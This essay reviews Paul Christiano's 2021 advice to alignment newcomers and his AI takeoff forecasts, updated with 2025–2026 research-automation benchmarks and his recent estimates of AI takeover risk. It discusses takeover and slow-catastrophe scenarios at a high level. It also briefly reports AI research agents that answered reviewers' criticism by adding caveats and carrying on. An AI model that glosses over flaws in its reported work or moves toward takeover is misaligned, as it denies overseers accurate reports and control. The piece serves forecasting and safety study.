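Christiano said so little relevant writing on alignment was public that newcomers "might as well read basically all of it" and form their own views on the core questions. Once they had done that, he advised making one small piece of progress on their own, such as replicating a machine learning paper and adding something minor, running an interesting experiment, or taking a theoretical discussion one step further. He thought this was a good way to start and to get access to mentors. He had done the same as an undergraduate by proving "little tiny theorems". Final projects for graduate classes had also been surprisingly valuable to him because they came with guidance on which problems were important.

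Christiano thought most people should join a team fairly soon because they need mentors or collaborators. Working alone is easier to start, but he saw it mainly as a stopgap, except for people who already know their way around the field and have a project one person can do. He would advise new PhDs who didn't want to train students to work outside universities. For those who did, he thought the choice depended on their research. He leaned against universities for his own kind of theory and for aligning large models, which benefits from a company's resources and customers.

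Another reader asked how many hours a week researchers should spend improving their rationality. Christiano wouldn't have set any aside for rationality as such, because he thought people mostly improve by getting better at what they already do. He suggested spending 5–10% of working time on reviews and reflection that won't benefit the current project. Another 10–20% could go on working in ways that are slower now but teach you something, such as trying an unfamiliar tool or asking for more advice than the job needs. The total is 15–30%, or 6 to 12 hours of a 40-hour week. He called the numbers "very made up", but his own average over his career had been roughly in that range.

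### The field in 2025 and 2026

Newcomers now enter a much larger field. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account from December 2025, describes a shared Berkeley office that housed 15 to 20 safety organisations, many of them very small. The physicist hadn't realised there were 20 in the world. Reading nearly everything is probably no longer practical, but newcomers can still form their own views on the core questions.

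Newcomers can still enter the field through personal contact and a small piece of work. The physicist met ARC's Michael Winer at a workshop and soon spent two weeks in Berkeley, working on small problems that suited a background in statistical physics. ARC typically starts people on a ten-week visit and hires them permanently if both sides are happy. It especially wants computer scientists, mathematicians and theoretical physicists, so there is still demand for the theoretical training that Christiano recommended. Anthropic also runs a fellowship for newcomers to work with its staff on safety research.

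Christiano would now emphasise different things in his advice. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that in 2016 he had underrated scientific understanding relative to inventing new methods, and that scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work. He expected ARC to grow rapidly and planned to hire more researchers. He was also advertising for an "automation lead" to get AI to do as much of ARC's technical work as possible.

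Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that the vast majority of people its writer met at leading labs were coding entirely through AI systems by May, and were increasingly leaving the testing to AI too. Being able to implement an algorithm by hand is therefore much less of an advantage for a beginner than it was in 2021.

AI is also getting good at choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. The eight research tasks were new and included choosing text for training a language model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with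 six attempts per task, and recruited 24 human experts who worked under the same limits. The best human attempt on each task was the standard.

Their main measure is how much computation a model needs to match a given score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach it and the model takes 20, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

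All eight tasks came with a clear score and quick feedback, and nobody had to choose the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but none of the human submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. The experts were still better at judging results. The best of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

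The Epoch AI study required more originality. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, with no internet access, and asked for a new way to improve a model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% at equal training time. Even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of the human method, so the models also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

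Choosing a research direction and knowing when to abandon it seem harder for AI than engineering. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help. But they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when AI reviewers criticised the research design, they added caveats and carried on. The original human researchers graded the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have affected their judgement, but they had also spent months on the same questions.

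Tests of judgement alone give similar results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for chance. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

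This casts the most doubt on the "unit of progress". A mentor can now learn little about a newcomer from a routine replication, since an AI can do most of the engineering. The same may soon be true of small theorems, because AI is already solving very hard open problems in mathematics. A newcomer would probably do better to show how they chose a question, or to find a flaw in a result that others had accepted. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, recommends a similar division of labour, in which AI takes the safety tasks with a clear numerical score, and people decide which scores matter, work out how things could go wrong and interpret surprises.

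The months of self-study still seem worthwhile, but now because someone who has run enough experiments to know how often luck looks like progress can catch the errors that Fable 5 and Sol left in their reports. Mentors and teams matter at least as much as before, since judgement is hard to learn alone. The advice to leave universities for work on large models needs an exception for evaluation, because Kirgis and Kapoor are at Princeton, and their experiments cost thousands of dollars and didn't need a company's data centre. The 10–20% of time that Christiano set aside for unfamiliar tools looks more worthwhile than it did in 2021, and may now be too little.

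## Forecasts of AI takeoff, from 2021 to 2026

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. The faster it is, the less time people will have to adapt. In the thread, Christiano measured takeoff by economic growth. He defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes the world economy double every four years. A takeoff is fast if a one-year doubling of world output starts before a four-year doubling has finished.

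World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year would take 100%. So even a slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history, but it would give people a few years of clearly abnormal growth before the most extreme growth began.

Whether they get that warning depends on how quickly AI's output grows. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works this out for an economy in which AI can do anything people can. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, so the economy had already doubled once, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead,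 the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, and growth figures would have shown hardly anything unusual by then.

### Christiano's numbers in 2021

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 25%. His median date for transformative AI was 2065, with perhaps a 25% chance by 2040.

He also told Daniel Kokotajlo that there would be a 70% chance of TAI within five years if all computer hardware suddenly became a trillion times faster, or 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He thought there was a 90% chance that this much computing power would be enough in principle, and an 80% chance that researchers could then adapt to it in time, which multiplies to 72%. Kokotajlo suggested that difficulty adapting to the sudden change shouldn't count, because he wanted to know how much computing power it would take to build TAI with existing ideas. Christiano's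 answer to that question would be close to 90%.

Another reader asked how many more ideas the field needed, counting only ideas about as big as switching to a better type of artificial neuron. Christiano thought it probably needed none, because the basic approach would eventually reach human-level ability and such ideas mostly multiply the benefits of better hardware. His median guess was that 10 orders of magnitude of progress remained, about half from hardware and half from software. If hardware and software each became twice as efficient every two years, their combined efficiency would grow tenfold every 3.3 years and cover the 10 orders of magnitude by about 2054, or sooner with bigger budgets.

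Christiano himself wrote that the guess might imply much shorter timelines than his normal view. He blamed this mostly on having answered thoughtlessly, but allowed that some of the difference might be a real signal from a different way of estimating.

### Siding with Hanson

The best-known argument about takeoff took place in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky thought an AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to spread through the economy more like earlier technologies, but he still expected fast growth. In a model he published in 2001, economic growth rises from a few per cent a year to about 40% once machines do most jobs.

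Christiano mostly agreed with Hanson. He thought past technical change was a good guide to AI, and that most of Yudkowsky's arguments for treating AI differently were fairly weak. But he had little faith in Hanson's numbers, which relied on a short and noisy record of past economic transitions. He called the justification for Hanson's timelines "almost comically flimsy". He would rather have seen Hanson debate Carl Shulman, who also expects very fast change. He imagined the two agreeing on most of the facts and disagreeing about whether to call the change a foom.

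Even so, he had recently raised his odds of a fast takeoff. He had been imagining that each doubling of the economy would take half as long as the one before, going from eight years to four, two and then one. Now he took more seriously the possibility that each would be four to eight times faster than the last, so an eight-year doubling could be followed directly by a one-year doubling. His reason, which had little to do with AI, was that current trends would already imply a faster transition than the Industrial Revolution if solar panels, robots and software kept improving without diminishing returns.

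Kokotajlo had looked for historical precedents for such a jump. In one near miss, world output doubled in the 300 years after about 1300, having failed to double in the previous 1,200. He didn't count it because output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period and then declined for two centuries.

### Would growth give a warning?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo had argued that the time to prevent a catastrophe might run out while GDP growth still looked normal. In the thread, he asked Christiano for the odds of six ways this could happen. Christiano gave rough guesses, and he had to reinterpret several of the questions to give a number.

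| Scenario | Christiano's odds | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 25% | A one-year doubling starts before a four-year doubling finishes |
| AI masters politics or war before it can speed up the economy | 10% | A small group of people can use AI to take over the world |
| AI becomes dangerous while it is still too expensive to automate much work | None given | He wasn't sure how this differed from the politics and war scenario |
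| Many people gain the means to make weapons of mass destruction | 5% | It happens before growth accelerates; he gave 50% for a version of it happening at any time |
| AI propaganda damages people's beliefs | 50% | At some point before growth accelerates, AI makes influential people's beliefs worse on balance |
| The leading projects keep their AI to themselves | 5% | So few people use the technology that world growth doesn't speed up |

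Adding these numbers doesn't give the probability of passing the point of no return, because Christiano thought most of the scenarios could happen without a point of no return. He also thought the phrase was ambiguous. If you assume nobody does anything out of the ordinary, the point might come well before powerful AI, because the outcome was always going to happen. If you assume unprecedented political will could suddenly appear, people could probably still turn back when the economy was doubling every year. He didn't think any reasonable definition made it very likely that the point would come before growth sped up.

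He found hoarding hard to imagine because a country that kept its AI to itself would need an enormous lead to stay ahead of one that used AI throughout its economy. A reader replied that a small lead might be enough if money couldn't buy faster progress, for instance if the best researchers were committed to their project and all the new chips were already taken. Competitors might also learn how a system works from its release.

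### A slow catastrophe

A reader asked Christiano to assume that AI had caused human extinction and to explain why. He described a gradual failure. In his scenario, companies don't follow the best available safety practices, and AI systems make bad long-term predictions that miss the risk of a general collapse. There is no dramatic moment when an AI seizes the cameras. Watchdogs explain fairly well what is going wrong, and people fix the most obvious problems. The remaining problems are still fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond sensibly, so things keep getting worse while everyone complains.

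COVID had made this story seem more likely to him. He had thought there was a moderate chance that society would show exceptional competence once a problem was very expensive and had everyone's attention, but the response to COVID struck him as "par for the course". He raised his odds of a slow AI disaster that everyone can see coming, and his overall odds of disaster, but said he hadn't worked out by how much.

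### The debate with Yudkowsky

Five months later, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff directly. In MIRI's summary, Christiano thought people essentially already had the technology for general AI, in systems such as GPT-3, and needed to scale it up steadily over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to build it yet, and that it would arrive as a surprise and very quickly change the world.

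Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually until AI was greatly speeding up programming. At some point, people and AI together would make progress on AI twice as fast as people alone. The next doubling of speed might take six months, and the one after that three. He thought a sudden leap by a single project was unlikely, because by then its rivals would have invested trillions of dollars and already found the easy improvements. He also argued that years before any AI could take off in a day, another should have been able to take off in a month, and it would already have done so.

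Yudkowsky thought this confused smooth progress in technology with smooth effects on the world. In a nuclear reactor, raising the neutron multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 makes a huge difference. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also doubted that useful AI would show up in economic growth, because regulation holds back so much of the economy. You can design a vaccine in a day and still wait a long time for permission to sell it. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% until everybody suddenly died.

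Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and data centres left plenty of room for growth, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. He thought it "very likely" that world growth would reach 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky disagreed, but Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky couldn't collect on a bet about this until the world ended. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano later made his forecast more precise, giving a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, caused by automation.

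### The Olympiad wager

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did find a disagreement that would be settled sooner. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, records their odds that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano said 8%, and gave 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem.

They bet credibility, measured in bits. Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was twice as likely as Christiano did, so Yudkowsky would earn one bit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had put the chance of no gold at 92% and Yudkowsky had put it at 84%. Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of TAI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

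In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model took two four-and-a-half-hour exams without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. One commenter on the wager doubted that this met its exact terms, but a prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and another commenter noted that Christiano had confirmed the result.

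Christiano lost, but he had warned that the wager mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It didn't test whether progress is smooth where many companies compete, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. But he thought a win would suggest that takeoff depended more on where people put their effort than on gradual scaling.

### Shorter timelines

In an October 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects a star's energy. Patel lists these figures in the episode notes as Christiano's "relatively modest timelines". Christiano took a Dyson sphere to mean about a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. That is a far more demanding threshold than an economy that doubles every four years, so his timelines had shortened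 by much more than a comparison with the 25% of 2021 suggests. He said a Dyson sphere by 2030 would probably need AI doing human jobs within three or four years.

The figures were also six to nine months old. When Patel pressed him, he guessed that a model with 100,000 times the effective training compute of GPT-4 had about an even chance of being as capable as people in the ways that matter. He gave similar odds that companies could then use it without a lot of tedious adjustment. He thought these guesses implied about 60% by 2040, and didn't know which number he would endorse on reflection.

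In September 2026, Christiano (2026) put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. In November he told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if development didn't slow down. He said the risk of a takeover in that year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions.

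It is hard to tell how much his view changed between September and November, because "more like 10% than 1%" describes only the rough size of the risk, and 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. Dividing the 10% by the one in three would not give the danger of superintelligence, because only the one in three assumes that nobody slows down. But he did point to new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

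He also thought slowing down would be harder than it sounds, because the labs' security was weak. If a lab paused for safety, someone could steal its models or methods and continue the work. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they had fixed their security, which he thought would take at least months.

### Research that speeds itself up

Christiano is now mainly concerned about the feedback loop he described to Yudkowsky in 2021. If AI can do all the work of AI research, better algorithms produce more and better automated researchers, who find still better algorithms. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of this work within 18 months. Christiano's guess is several months to several years. He thinks that six months after reaching that point, AI could have made more algorithmic progress than people have since 2017, when the design behind today's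 language models appeared.

The loop speeds up only if the speed of research grows faster than its difficulty. Suppose AI researchers take 12 months to double their speed, and each further doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last. Working twice as fast, they finish the next doubling in nine months, and the one after that in less than seven. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work, the next one takes 18 months and the loop slows down. Christiano thinks the existing evidence suggests that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power, but he calls that evidence very uncertain.

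A sceptic has good reasons to expect a slower loop. AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The best models now choose experiments more efficiently than human experts, but the quality of their final results is improving much more slowly. Faster research also wouldn't necessarily lead to explosive economic growth. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which thanks Christiano for comments on a draft, argues that a popular model of accelerating growth probably exaggerates how much innovation drove the economy before modern times. It concludes that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than people might think.

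None of this rules out Christiano's scenario, because a lab could produce a dangerous system long before anyone built enough factories to double world output. This would lead to catastrophe in a very different way from the slow decline he described in 2021, though he still has a low opinion of institutions. In November he doubted that the labs had good enough risk assessment and governance to notice when things started to go wrong.

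### How the 2021 answers have fared

Economic growth still looks fairly ordinary. Axios reported in November that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which would double it in about 16 years. Part of this growth came from investment in AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. These figures cover only one country, but both are far below 19%.

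The 2065 median for TAI hasn't failed yet, but Christiano has clearly abandoned it, and the guess of 10 OOMs that he partly retracted in 2021 pointed in the better direction. His Olympiad forecast was wrong, as was his prediction in the debate with Yudkowsky that Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI. He had made the same bet over the previous year by holding other semiconductor shares instead of Nvidia. Those shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%, and he said this made him like the bet even more. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company in 2024.

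Christiano did better on how AI would improve. Coding assistants improved gradually until they did most of the programming at leading labs, and AI began to take over parts of AI research well before it could do all of it. This is much closer to what he told Yudkowsky than to a prototype that appears suddenly. But Yudkowsky has so far been right that AI could become very capable without much effect on economic growth.

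The 25% chance of a fast takeoff now looks too low, even by Christiano's own estimates. If world growth jumped to 19% at the start of 2027 and stayed there, a four-year doubling wouldn't finish until the end of 2030. Superintelligence that arrived in 2027 and doubled world output within a year or two would therefore count as a fast takeoff by his 2021 definition. He could avoid this conclusion only by expecting a long delay between superintelligence and its effects on the economy, or a deliberate slowdown.

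His confidence that growth would give some warning is also in doubt. He now takes seriously the possibility of a takeover in the next year, which would almost certainly come before 10% world growth. It is too early to say who was right about the point of no return, and the offer of four years of rapid growth before 2045 still has many years to run. His 50% forecast that AI would make influential people's beliefs worse may never be settled, because there is no agreed way to measure it.
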